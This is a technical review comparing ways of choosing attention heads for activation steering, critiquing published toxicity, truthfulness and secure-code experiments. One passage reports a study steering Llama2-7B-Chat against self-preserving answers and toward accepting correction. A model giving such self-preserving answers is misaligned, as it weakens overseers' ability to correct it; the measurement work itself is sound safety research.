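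Ranking heads by the magnitude of their knockout effect picks C. This head outputs about 3 on both safe and unsafe prompts, and setting it to zero removes all of that output, most of which is unrelated to safety. Steering C would have an effect of only 0.1, in the opposite direction. Ranking by signed effect would pick B here, but only because C's means happen to be positive. If they were −3.05 and −2.95, C's steering effect would still be 0.1, but its knockout effect would be +3.05 and it would rank first under either rule.

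Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe the problem as a dose that the experimenter doesn't choose. On their scale, a component's normal value on the prompt is +1, its value on the contrast prompt is −1, and the midpoint is 0. A knockout lands at

dose = 2 × midpoint / (contrast value − original value)

The dose is 0 for heads A and B, so a knockout takes them halfway to the contrast value. The dose for head C is 60. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses were nearly linear between −1 and +1 but levelled off well beyond −1, so even the −2.95 for head C is an extrapolation that might not hold in a real network.

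In real models, too, a head can be necessary for a task but not useful for controlling it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found five heads in a Qwen model whose removal badly damaged arithmetic with clock times. Copying the most important head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control patch from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The head seems to carry general context that the model needs rather than a separate instruction to add. Quirke ran the full set of controls in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, none of which involved safety.

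### When a probe is a good guide

Rearranging the one-number formulas gives the steering effect in terms of probe accuracy:

steering effect per unit of strength = 2 · g · s · Φ⁻¹(accuracy)

If g · s is about the same for every head, the probe and attribution patching rank the heads in the same order, and the probe doesn't require a backward pass or a definition of M. Similar gradients alone don't guarantee the same order. Suppose two heads both have a gradient of 1. The first has a gap of 1 and noise of 1, for a probe accuracy of 0.69, and the second has a gap of 0.2 and noise of 0.05, for an accuracy of 0.98. The probe ranks the second head higher, although steering the first changes M five times as much.

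Gradients are somewhat alike within a layer because every head in the layer adds to the same stream. If u is the gradient of M with respect to the stream after the attention step, a head's own gradient is Qᵀu, so gradients in the same layer share u and differ only through Q. Across layers u also changes, which adds another source of error to a probe ranking. A probe ranking is therefore more reliable for choosing among heads in one layer than across the whole model.

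There is also a statistical argument for probes that does not appear in the causal formulas. A developer has to estimate v from a limited number of examples. With 50 independent examples per class and noise of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 0.5 × √(2/50) = 0.1. For head C this is as large as the gap, so the estimated vector would point the wrong way about one time in six. A gradient score would then multiply a real gradient by a displacement that is mostly noise, and a selector that keeps the largest of a thousand such products will tend to keep some heads that scored high by chance. High probe accuracy on validation data protects well against this. A sensible compromise would drop the heads whose probes perform at chance and rank the rest by gradient, though accuracy helps little in choosing among heads whose probes are all near 100%.

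### Where the causal advantage should shrink or reverse

The formulas hold for small pushes, but practical steering often uses larger ones. Even for a single patch, the linear estimate can be badly wrong. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found an R² of only 0.27, with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five most important components in fourteen combinations of model and task. The average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One head in GPT-2, a small early model, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. The errors may be concentrated in a few components. In the GPT-2 experiments of *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, four components accounted for 80% of the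 total error.

Steering often moves a head's activations much further than a patch does. ITI moved each selected head by 15 standard deviations. If the activations in its best head were normally distributed within each class, an accuracy of 83.3% implies a gap between class means of about 1.4 standard deviations, so ITI pushed that head more than ten times as far as a patch would. A gradient measured at the starting point may be a poor guide to the effect of such a large move, and exact patching tests only about the first tenth of the distance.

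M can also mislead at high strength even when the linear approximation holds perfectly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses difference-in-means steering in a simplified language model whose logits are linear in α. It proves that as α increases, the probability of most words associated with the target concept rises, peaks and then falls, because all the probability eventually goes to a few words. Tests on real language models showed the same pattern. In the simplified model, M for a pair of words is a difference of logits, so it can keep rising linearly after the wanted word's probability has peaked. Two selectors that look different at moderate strength may both lead to repetitive nonsense at high strength.

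Backup is another complication. When an experimenter removes one head, other parts of the network often make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for whole layers of heads, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a simple way to measure it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's score but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up about 0.3.

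Knockout therefore understates the work that a head normally does. Whether this makes a causal score misleading for steering depends on how the compensation works. If other components respond only when something is removed, steering might never trigger them, because it removes nothing. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these components are always active and oppose a signal in proportion to its size. They varied the signal in one or two key neurons in each of four models that were judging statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them by opposing the signal. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well. If most heads' signals are opposed in this way, steering will meet the same resistance, and a low causal score is correct. The gradient includes that resistance because it follows every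 path to the output, whereas direct logit attribution leaves it out. But Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, at a single answer token, and mostly with neurons.

Backup heads do little in normal use but may be good places to steer, and whether patching finds them depends on which prompt the experimenter starts from. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the experiment. The first runs the model on the normal prompt and inserts a head's value from the altered prompt, and the second does the reverse. In GPT-2's circuit for working out who receives an object, the first version gave backup heads misleadingly low scores. The two versions' rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed by one word, but only 0.10 for a number-comparison task in a larger GPT-2. Safety steering starts from the prompt the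 model handles badly and pushes toward the good value, so it needs the version that patches in the same direction. Circuit research usually uses the opposite version, so a developer who reuses standard code could end up with the wrong ranking.

Causal selectors can do worse than correlational ones when heads work only together. Let M = z₁ × z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the outputs of two heads, both near 0 on unsafe prompts and near 1 on safe ones. Starting from (0, 0), changing either output alone leaves M at 0, so attribution patching and exact patching both give each head a score of zero. Raising both outputs to 1 raises M by 1. If the noise in each output has a standard deviation of 0.25, a probe on either head would be 98% accurate, so a probe selector would pick the pair that a single-head causal selector misses.

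Redundancy causes the opposite error, because patching assigns a full score to each of two heads that do the same job. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) suggests such overlap as one reason patching one head at a time overlooked some first-layer heads in Gemma-3-12B that another score ranked highly. Removing that score's top heads together did serious damage.

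The joint effect of steering a set of heads includes the sum of their individual effects and a cross term for every pair, which makes 1,128 cross terms for 48 heads. To second order, the cross terms grow with the square of the steering strength α, while the individual effects grow in proportion to α. Single-head scores should therefore become less informative as either α or k increases. The cross terms can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 with values from altered prompts did less damage than replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit.

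Causal scores also become less reliable when the steering vector differs from the displacement that the selector tested. ITI, for example, scales a direction by the head's standard deviation instead of adding the raw difference in means. In the three-head example at α = 1, this scaling lowers A from 0.04 to about 0.02 and raises B from 0.8 to about 1.08, but it raises C from 0.1 to about 0.50, because the size of the push no longer depends mainly on the gap between the classes. B still ranks first, but with other numbers the order could change. The developer can fix this by multiplying the average gradient by the vector they will actually add.

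Training the vector removes much of what attribution patching measures. The first-order effect can be written as

g · v = ‖g‖ · ‖v‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the steering vector. With a difference-in-means vector, the data fix the angle, and it may be good for one head and poor for the next. An attribution score finds the heads where it happens to be good. A trained vector can turn toward the gradient wherever the developer places it, so cos θ approaches 1 for every head and only the size of the gradient still separates them. Two random directions in a 128-dimensional head have a typical cosine of about 0.09, so training could make a poorly aligned head about eleven times as responsive, while a well-aligned head gains little. If training also lets the vector grow longer, even a small gradient is less of a handicap.

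Trained vectors can also produce effects that patching never tests. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) attributes this to saturated attention. A token that receives a small share w of a head's attention gains a large share only after its attention score rises by about log(1/w), which is 4.6 for a share of 1%. A learned direction can produce a change that large where swapping in the activation from another prompt does not.

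Finally, a causal score is only as good as M, which can rise while both of its answers remain too unlikely to appear. Shafran and Geva's responsiveness factor captures this problem. The effect of steering on a concept's words was 95% lower where responsiveness was low than where all three factors were high. A head's importance can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), knocking out three heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a visual reasoning task to chance, but accuracy returned to 100% when the model reasoned in words first. A selector that scores the first token of a direct answer could therefore rank those heads at the top even if the deployed model reasons first and hardly depends on them.

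### Predictions

Attribution patching and exact patching should outperform probes most when steering uses raw difference-in-means vectors at low or moderate strength, the prompts are closely matched, and M resembles the behaviour the judge scores. The lead should narrow as α or k grows. A study that reports only results at each selector's best strength could therefore find a smaller difference than one that averages over moderate strengths, even with the same models and heads.

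Causal selectors should have the smallest advantage over correlational ones when the steering vectors are trained. Experiments that combine several selectors with several steering methods, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' do, can test this directly. A large and consistent causal advantage with trained vectors would suggest that the gradient's size varies more between heads than its alignment does.

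Before steering, developers can test whether probes are a good way to choose heads by computing g · s along the steering direction for each head and checking how much it varies across heads. If it varies little, probe and gradient rankings should largely agree, and probes should do about as well with less compute. The heads with the most accurate probes should often be weak places to steer if the variation is large.

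Knockout should be a poor guide to additive steering, and worst for heads whose average output is large compared with the difference between classes. It should do better for heads whose class means lie on opposite sides of zero, like A and B, because setting their output to zero moves it partway toward the safe value. If heads chosen by knockout steered just as well when their average outputs were large, the first-order account would be missing something important about how heads respond to steering.

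## Tests of selectors that infer causation from recorded activations

Two selectors presented as causal have beaten the probe selector in published experiments, although neither changes a head while ranking it. The PNS score from *CausalDetox* is a linear fit to toxicity labels, adjusted for influences that the heads share. REAL, first published as DEAL, replaces each linear probe with a more flexible classifier.

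### The toxicity comparison

Wang and colleagues compared PNS with the probe selector on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model continued toxic sentences, and Detoxify, a publicly available classifier, scored the continuations from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

Both selectors used the same data, with sentences from three datasets. ParaDetox pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites written by people. ToxiGen (machine-written) and Implicit Hate (written by people) have no such pairs, so Wang and colleagues had another model, Vicuna-13B, write a toxic and a polite paraphrase of each sentence. For two-fold cross-validation, they split the data in half, chose heads and computed steering vectors on one half, and tested on the other. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

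| Dataset | Model | No steering | Probe heads | PNS heads | PNS lead over probes | Larger reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.2499 | 0.2081 | 0.1829 | 0.0252 | 0.0168 |
| ToxiGen | Vicuna-7B | 0.1778 | 0.1640 | 0.1391 | 0.0249 | 0.0657 |
| ToxiGen | Mistral-7B | 0.1591 | 0.1331 | 0.1212 | 0.0119 | 0.0047 |
| ToxiGen | Qwen-7B | 0.2555 | 0.1731 | 0.1524 | 0.0207 | 0.0358 |
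| Implicit Hate | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.2985 | 0.2360 | 0.2142 | 0.0218 | 0.0181 |
| Implicit Hate | Vicuna-7B | 0.2278 | 0.1950 | 0.1547 | 0.0403 | 0.0209 |
| Implicit Hate | Mistral-7B | 0.2361 | 0.2171 | 0.1936 | 0.0235 | 0.0403 |
| Implicit Hate | Qwen-7B | 0.2833 | 0.1671 | 0.1446 | 0.0225 | 0.0371 |
| ParaDetox | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.4751 | 0.3785 | 0.3640 | 0.0145 | 0.0529 |
| ParaDetox | Vicuna-7B | 0.3865 | 0.3580 | 0.3475 | 0.0105 | 0.0266 |
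| ParaDetox | Mistral-7B | 0.3102 | 0.2826 | 0.2477 | 0.0349 | 0.0339 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen-7B | 0.4559 | 0.4345 | 0.3811 | 0.0534 | 0.0258 |

Steering PNS heads gave the lowest toxicity in all 12 rows. On average, steering the probe selector's heads lowered toxicity by 0.047, and switching to PNS heads lowered it by another 0.025. The paper's abstract reports an "up to 5.34%" greater reduction. That figure is the largest of the 12 leads, 0.0534 for Qwen on ParaDetox, and is an absolute difference in toxicity score.

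A toxicity classifier also gives low toxicity scores to nonsense. When Wang and colleagues steered 72 LLaMA heads at α = 10, toxicity on ParaDetox fell to 0.011, but GPT-4o-mini rated the text's fluency at only 0.45 out of 2. The advantage of PNS heads over probe heads doesn't seem to come from garbled text, since PNS heads had a higher fluency rating in nine rows and the same rating in two. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, was lower with PNS heads in eight rows.

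The 12 rows are not independent, because the same four models appear three times each and two of the datasets contain paraphrases by the same model. Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments shows that the datasets are closely related. Steering LLaMA with vectors computed on ToxiGen gave a toxicity of 0.2163 on Implicit Hate, against 0.2142 with that dataset's own vectors, and 0.3634 against 0.3640 on ParaDetox. If the selectors were equally good, 12 wins out of 12 independent rows would happen about once in 4,096 tries, but if each model counts only once, four wins out of four would happen one time in 16.

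The reported spreads add to the doubt, because the lead exceeds both selectors' spreads in only six of the 12 rows. Wang and colleagues don't define the spread, but it is unlikely to be sampling error over the full dataset. The unsteered LLaMA has a spread of 0.034 on ToxiGen, whereas a score between 0 and 1 with the same average would have a standard error of at most about 0.008, even over half of the 6,566 examples. Since both selectors used the same two halves, reporting the lead on each half would have been more informative than reporting a separate spread for each selector.

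### Which settings each selector got

The main comparison used α = 5 throughout, with 36 heads for LLaMA and Qwen, 18 for Vicuna and 5 for Mistral. Wang and colleagues don't report tuning α or the number of heads (k) separately for the probe selector. They published sweeps over both settings for PNS on all four models but none for the probes, so readers can't tell how well the probe selector would have done at its own best setting.

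This matters most for Mistral on ParaDetox. PNS reached a toxicity of 0.2477 at the chosen setting, the best of its five settings that still produced coherent text. At the other four, its toxicity was between 0.2888 and 0.3162, worse than the probe selector's 0.2826 at its one reported setting. The setting chosen for Qwen on ParaDetox was also the best in the PNS sweep. PNS still beat the reported probe result at four of the five other Qwen settings, but its lead shrank from 0.053 to about 0.02 at α = 5 with 18 or 72 heads. These two rows have the largest and third-largest leads in the table, so tuning probably accounts for part of the average lead.

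In one row, the result for Vicuna on ToxiGen is identical to that of the 36-head run in the appendix, although the stated number of heads for Vicuna is 18. Using the 18-head result, 0.1444, would reduce the lead from 0.025 to 0.020.

Steering may also have shifted the two sets of heads by different amounts. The paper's formula shifts each head by α times the head's standard deviation times its raw difference in means, so heads with larger outputs shift more. Wang and colleagues don't report the average size of the shift for either set.

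The best evidence that the choice of heads matters comes from a smaller experiment, on LLaMA and ToxiGen only. Each prompt's steering vector was built from the 256 most similar training examples, and k stayed at 36 and α at 5 while the method of choosing heads varied. Toxicity was 0.2499 without steering, 0.2446 with random heads, 0.2041 with probe heads and 0.1728 with PNS heads. Fluency was almost the same for probe and PNS heads. Random heads barely reduced toxicity, so probe accuracy is a useful guide for choosing heads, and PNS improved on it by about three quarters as much as the probes improved on random heads.

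A second control in the same appendix is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues shuffled the non-toxic examples among the retrieved neighbours to break up the pairs, and toxicity returned to 0.2482. But a difference in means doesn't depend on how the examples are paired, so the shuffle should have changed the vector only slightly, through the extra weight that the method gives to more similar examples. Either the shuffle drew on other examples or something else in the set-up changed.

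### Human ratings

Wang and colleagues also had people rate the toxicity of LLaMA's outputs. The average rating was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with steering on heads chosen by probes, and 0.184 with steering on heads chosen by PNS.

In the human evaluation, PNS beats probes by 0.019. The paper's protocol describes 60 prompts, 20 from each dataset, with one output per prompt from each of the three conditions. That gives 60 outputs per condition, so the difference is about one output (0.019 × 60 ≈ 1.1). However, the instructions to the raters mention 60 outputs in total. If that means 20 per condition, the difference is less than half an output.

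Both raters had co-written the paper, but they didn't know which method had produced each text. They agreed on 87% of the toxicity ratings, so they disagreed on about eight outputs in every 60. If the outputs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be about 0.07, which is larger than even the 0.056 gap between PNS and no steering. The reported averages of 0.240, 0.203 and 0.184 also don't fit two yes-or-no ratings of 60 outputs, because no whole number of toxic ratings out of 120 rounds to any of them. Some ratings may be missing, or the averaging may have been more complicated than the paper describes.

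The human ratings point the same way as Detoxify, but they are far too few to confirm the difference between selectors.

### Switching off the selected heads

PNS scores come from recorded activations, but Wang and colleagues tested the resulting ranking with an intervention. They switched off the top-ranked heads in LLaMA, without any steering, and measured toxicity on ToxiGen. They repeated the test with the probe selector's ranking.

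| Heads switched off | Toxicity, PNS ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking | Perplexity, PNS ranking | Perplexity, probe ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2499 | 0.2499 | 13.01 | 13.01 |
| 6 | 0.2327 | 0.2443 | 12.94 | 18.95 |
| 12 | 0.2250 | 0.2577 | 14.01 | 17.88 |
| 24 | 0.2179 | 0.2372 | 15.40 | 16.18 |
| 36 | 0.2088 | 0.2392 | 16.09 | 30.53 |

The experiment that switches heads off is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, because it changes the model and measures the resulting text. Toxicity fell steadily as more PNS heads were switched off, and was 16% lower with 36 off. Switching off probe heads had a smaller and less regular effect. So the heads that PNS ranks highly seem to contribute to toxic output, at least as a group.

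The experiment has no random-head control, so it is unclear how much of the 16% would come from removing any 36 heads. It also covers only one model and one dataset, and the reductions at 6, 12 and 24 heads are all smaller than the 0.034 spread reported for the unsteered model. The two measures of damage disagree with 36 probe heads off. Perplexity more than doubled, but GPT-4o-mini's fluency rating was 1.53, about the same as for the intact model.

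Even a clean result here would support only the necessity half of PNS. Testing sufficiency would require putting the toxic pattern into these heads on harmless prompts and checking whether the model produces toxic text. In theory, knocking out heads is also a poor guide to the effect of additive steering, so the knockout result can't replace the steering comparison.

Two other checks in the paper don't compare the selectors. Steering PNS heads at the main settings lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points depending on the model, but Wang and colleagues didn't test the probe heads on it. They also say tests on Vicuna-13B confirm that the method works on larger models, but the table for those tests lists only the unsteered model and ITI, and no ITI setting lowered toxicity by more than 0.009.

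### REAL: a more flexible probe

*REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was motivated by a different criticism of linear probes, that a head may encode a behaviour in a way that no weighted sum of its activations can detect. The first version, DEAL, described the method as a causal-attribution framework, but the later version dropped both that description and the name.

The method trains a separate autoencoder for each head, in four steps.

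1. Record the head's output z at the last token of each labelled answer. An encoder compresses z to half its length and cuts the result into eight segments.
2. Replace each segment with the nearest of 32 learned vectors, so that eight code numbers now stand for z. Training rewards codes from which a decoder can reconstruct z, and also rewards codes that place answers with the same label close together.
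3. Train two small sequence models on the codes, one on truthful answers and one on untruthful answers. For a new answer, compute r = log P(codes under the truthful model) − log P(codes under the untruthful model).
4. Score the head by the probability that a randomly chosen truthful answer has a higher r than a randomly chosen untruthful one.

That final probability is the AUC, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. None of the four steps changes the language model's activations or uses its output, so REAL is a non-linear probe and a correlational selector. It is also slow to train for a probe, taking about 50 seconds per head, or some 14 hours for 1,024 heads trained one after another, although several can run at once.

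Zhan and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, mostly using MC1, the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model gives the best answer a higher probability than any false one. They steered 48 heads with difference-in-means vectors.

| Model | No steering | Probe heads | REAL heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.46 | 27.42 | 34.27 |
| Llama2-7B | 26.89 | 32.90 | 39.29 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.52 | 32.80 | 36.97 |
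| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.38 | 35.01 | 38.68 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.56 | 36.71 | 42.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.53 | 30.72 | 45.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.21 | 24.48 | 44.43 |

REAL beat the probe selector on all seven models, and again on MC2, the share of probability given to true answers. The headline improvement of 81.5% over the probe selector comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where steering the probe heads severely lowered the score. Compared with no steering, REAL raised that model's score by only 4.2 points, or about 10%. Steering the probe heads scored worse than no steering on four of the seven models. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the newer models' attention design, in which groups of heads share some computation. But REAL steered the same models successfully with the same kind of vector, so the design can't be the whole explanation.

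The main results also combine the effects of two changes. REAL chooses different heads, and it multiplies each head's steering strength by the head's score relative to the highest score. Zhan and colleagues separated these effects on Llama2-7B-Chat by also running REAL's heads at fixed strengths. At strengths of 5 and 10, REAL's heads and the probe heads scored within half a point of each other. At 20, the probe heads had fallen to 26.1 while REAL's heads reached 38.1. With each selector at its best fixed strength, REAL's heads scored 38.1 and the probe heads 35.2, so the choice of heads added about 3 points on this model. Scaling the strengths added nearly 5 more, raising REAL's best score to 42.8.

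REAL's selection of heads showed a clearer advantage in a test on the same model that varied the number of heads steered. With ten heads at fixed strength, REAL scored 37.6 and the probe selector scored 31.4. With all 1,024 heads steered, both scored 17.8 because the two interventions are then the same.

Zhan and colleagues found similar results for free-form answers on the two models they tested, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. For Llama2-7B-Chat, truthfulness was 33% without steering, 55% with probe heads and 78% with REAL. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the figures were 76%, 57% and 81%. Answers with REAL were also more informative on both models. On two other question-answering tasks, steering Llama2-7B-Chat with the heads REAL chose on TruthfulQA beat steering with probe heads by 4 and 6 percentage points.

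The advantage was small on multiple choice when the steering vectors were trained. LoFiT, an earlier method, learns a scaling factor for each head, keeps the heads with the largest factors, and then trains a vector for each. Replacing its heads with REAL's raised MC1 by 1.3 to 1.5 points on three models. The first-order theory suggests this gain should be small, since a trained vector can adapt to whichever head is chosen. The truthfulness of Llama2-7B-Chat's free-form answers rose more, from 68% to 75%.

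The study's tests closest to safety, on traits such as willingness to accept correction and survival instinct, compare steering the five highest-ranked layers of Llama2-7B-Chat with steering the five lowest-ranked. They don't compare REAL with probes. The top layers usually had more effect, but the difference was small in the case that matters most, steering against the survival instinct. This lowered the probability of self-preserving answers from 0.534 to 0.322 with the top layers and to 0.355 with the bottom ones.

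### Why a better score from recordings can win

It isn't obvious why a non-linear probe should find better heads for a difference-in-means vector. If a head separates truthful from untruthful answers only non-linearly, its two class averages may be nearly equal, which would make the vector close to zero. Perhaps REAL's score is less noisy. Zhan and colleagues found that halving the training data hurt the probe selector much more than it hurt REAL, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

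The source of PNS's advantage is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues didn't test the selector without its adjustment for shared influences, so the whole advantage could come from using a finer measure of fit than probe accuracy. Repeating the 12 comparisons without the adjustment would show whether the adjustment contributes.

Neither study ranked heads by activation patching or attribution patching, so their results can't show that scores based on interventions are better. They do show that a developer can often compute a better score for choosing heads than probe accuracy from the same recordings. This makes causal selection harder to justify, because a patching score that outperforms ITI's probes may still do worse than a better correlational score.

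## A comparison on secure code, where the winner depends on the measure

*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which heads to steer so that a language model writes code with fewer security holes. One ranks heads by probe accuracy and the other by knockout, which is an intervention. Both used the same kind of steering vector. Steering the heads chosen by knockout gave fewer vulnerabilities of all five types tested, but it also tended to produce more code that didn't work. On a score combining safety with correctness, the two methods tied on average.

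### Two rankings of the same model's heads

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads, and covered five types of vulnerability in Python code:

- Path traversal: a file name supplied by a user reaches files outside the intended folder.
- Cross-site scripting: a web page runs a script that an attacker submitted.
- Code injection: the program executes a user's input as code.
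- Improper certificate validation: the program skips the check on who is at the other end of a connection.
- Unsafe deserialization: loading stored data can run code hidden in it.

Yan and Yao made the contrastive pairs from the model's own answers. They sampled ten answers to each programming task and labelled them with CodeQL, which searches source code for insecure patterns without running it. In 4,260 pairs, both the safe and the vulnerable answer came from the same ordinary prompt. They used these pairs to build the probes and the steering vectors. Another 5,082 pairs, used only in the knockout experiments, took the vulnerable answer from a prompt that asked for insecure code.

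The probe selector was the same as ITI's but averaged each head's output over the whole answer instead of using only the last token. The knockout score used M with each answer's log-probability averaged over its tokens, and each knockout lasted for the whole answer. Yan and Yao computed this score only for the 256 heads with the most accurate probes for each vulnerability type.

For both selectors, steering then used difference-in-means vectors on 16, 32, 64 or 128 heads, at five strengths from 1 to 10. The 274 test questions came from SecCodePLT, a benchmark of security-sensitive programming tasks. Path traversal had 70 questions, and each of the other vulnerability types had 51. The model wrote one answer per question. CodeQL checked each answer for the relevant vulnerability, and GPT-4.1, instructed to ignore security, judged whether the answer did what the task asked.

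### Probe rank and knockout effect

Among the 256 heads, probe rank had almost no relation to knockout effect. The rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was between −0.072 and 0.023 on all five vulnerability types. The head with the strongest causal effect on each type ranked between 64th and 249th by probe, so choosing the top 32 heads by probe would have missed all five. If the two rankings were unrelated, all five heads would rank 64th or worse about one time in four, so their ranks fit the near-zero correlations and don't suggest that a high probe rank predicts a weak causal effect.

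Leaving out the other 768 heads is a problem. If a university admits only applicants with high entrance exam scores, those scores may hardly predict grades among its students, because the students all scored about the same. The exam may still be good at telling strong applicants from weak ones. In a simulation by Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, an entrance test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants but only 0.37 among the 20% admitted. Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024) found in *Beyond Correlation* that rank correlations are distorted in the same way.

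A standard formula estimates how much a narrowed range matters. As Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) give it in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, the correlation in the full group is

ρ = r·(S/s) / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1))

where r is the correlation in the selected group, and S and s are the standard deviations of the selection score in the full and selected groups. If probe accuracies follow a normal curve, the top quarter has about half the spread of the whole, so S/s is about 2. A correlation of 0.3 across all 1,024 heads would then shrink to 0.15 among the top 256, and one of 0.7 would shrink to 0.43.

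With 256 heads, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.06. A correlation of 0.43 would have been obvious, but one of 0.15 could go unnoticed on a single vulnerability type, though probably not on all five. The results are therefore strong evidence against a close relation across the whole model and weaker evidence against a modest one. However, the formula assumes that one straight line describes all the heads. If heads with useless probes also have no causal effect, and accuracy stops mattering above some threshold, the probe would be a good screen even though the top 256 heads showed no correlation.

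Three other features of the comparison could hide a relation between probe accuracy and knockout effect. First, the correlation uses the signed effect, so it would be zero if accurate probes found influential heads but half of them promoted safe code and half promoted vulnerable code. Second, the probe ranking is noisy. On three of the five types, the validation data contained only about 160 answers, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 3 percentage points, enough to reorder heads with similar scores. Third, the knockout scores came from pairs that the probes never saw.

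The causal selector in the steering experiment also depends on the probes. It takes the 256 heads with the highest probe accuracy, then ranks them by knockout. This is a sensible way to save compute, but the experiment can't show how well knockout alone would do, or whether it would find better heads among the 768 that the probes screened out.

### Fewer vulnerabilities, less working code

The table gives the published result for each selector, in percent. The joint score is C(1 − V), where C is the share of correct answers and V the share of vulnerable ones.

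| Vulnerability type | Vulnerable, no steering | Vulnerable, probe heads | Vulnerable, knockout heads | Correct, no steering | Correct, probe heads | Correct, knockout heads | Joint, probe heads | Joint, knockout heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 | 34.3 | 27.1 | 72.9 | 77.1 | 54.3 | 50.6 | 39.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 | 52.9 | 17.6 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 42.4 | 64.6 |
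| Code injection | 51.0 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 9.8 | 14.0 | 6.5 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 55.2 | 60.8 | 49.8 | 56.0 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 | 23.5 | 19.6 | 58.8 | 70.6 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 44.1 |

The knockout heads have the lower vulnerability rate in every row, but some gaps are tiny. With 51 questions, one question is about 2 percentage points. The gap is one question on certificate validation, where both selectors did slightly worse than no steering, and two on unsafe deserialization. It is five questions out of 70 on path traversal and six on code injection, both small enough to be chance. On cross-site scripting it is 18 questions, about four standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Yan and Yao published significance tests comparing their final method with the unsteered model, but none comparing the two selectors.

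The knockout heads' advantage averages 12.0 points over the five types, and 6.2 without cross-site scripting. Yan and Yao report an average of 14.6 points, which is the figure when certificate validation is left out. They may have added that type's result for probe-ranked heads with the difference-in-means vector later without updating the average, since the full comparison of methods in their appendix has no row for it. The 55.2% correctness rate reported for that result is also odd, because no whole number of answers out of 51 gives it.

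CodeQL also misses vulnerabilities. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) manually checked a sample of answers to tasks from the same benchmark and found 21 that were vulnerable, of which CodeQL had flagged only 2. CodeQL may have done better for Yan and Yao, because they chose vulnerability types with validated CodeQL queries. They describe their figure as a rate of detectable vulnerabilities. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own CodeQL results.

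On the joint score, the probe heads do better on path traversal, code injection and unsafe deserialization, and the knockout heads do better on the other two. Both average 42.2, compared with 32.3 for the unsteered model. This tie again depends largely on cross-site scripting, without which the probe heads average 42.1 and the knockout heads 36.6. Knockout is therefore the better choice for a developer who counts only vulnerabilities, but neither method is clearly better for one who also needs the code to work.

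### Safe and correct in the same answer

Multiplying two rates gives the share of answers that are both safe and correct only if the two properties are independent. If half the answers are safe and half are correct, the joint score is 25%, but the actual share could be zero if none of the safe answers are correct.

Dai and colleagues studied four other methods for making models write safer code. With one model, they examined the cases in which working but insecure code became secure but stopped working. In 60% to 92% of these cases, depending on the method, the new answer simply left out the code related to the vulnerability.

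*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced secure-pass@k, a measure that avoids the problem. With one answer per question, it is the share of answers that pass both the security check and the functional tests. An answer containing only comments has no vulnerabilities but gets no credit. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) uses this measure as its main result, and *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) also requires the same answer to pass both tests.

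The published rates still limit the share of answers that can be both safe and correct, which must be at least C − V and at most the smaller of C and 1 − V. On cross-site scripting, this gives 61% to 78% for the knockout heads and 37% to 47% for the probe heads, so the knockout heads produced more safe and correct answers there. On the other four types, the ranges overlap and either selector could have produced more, so finding out which did would require counting the answers that passed both checks.

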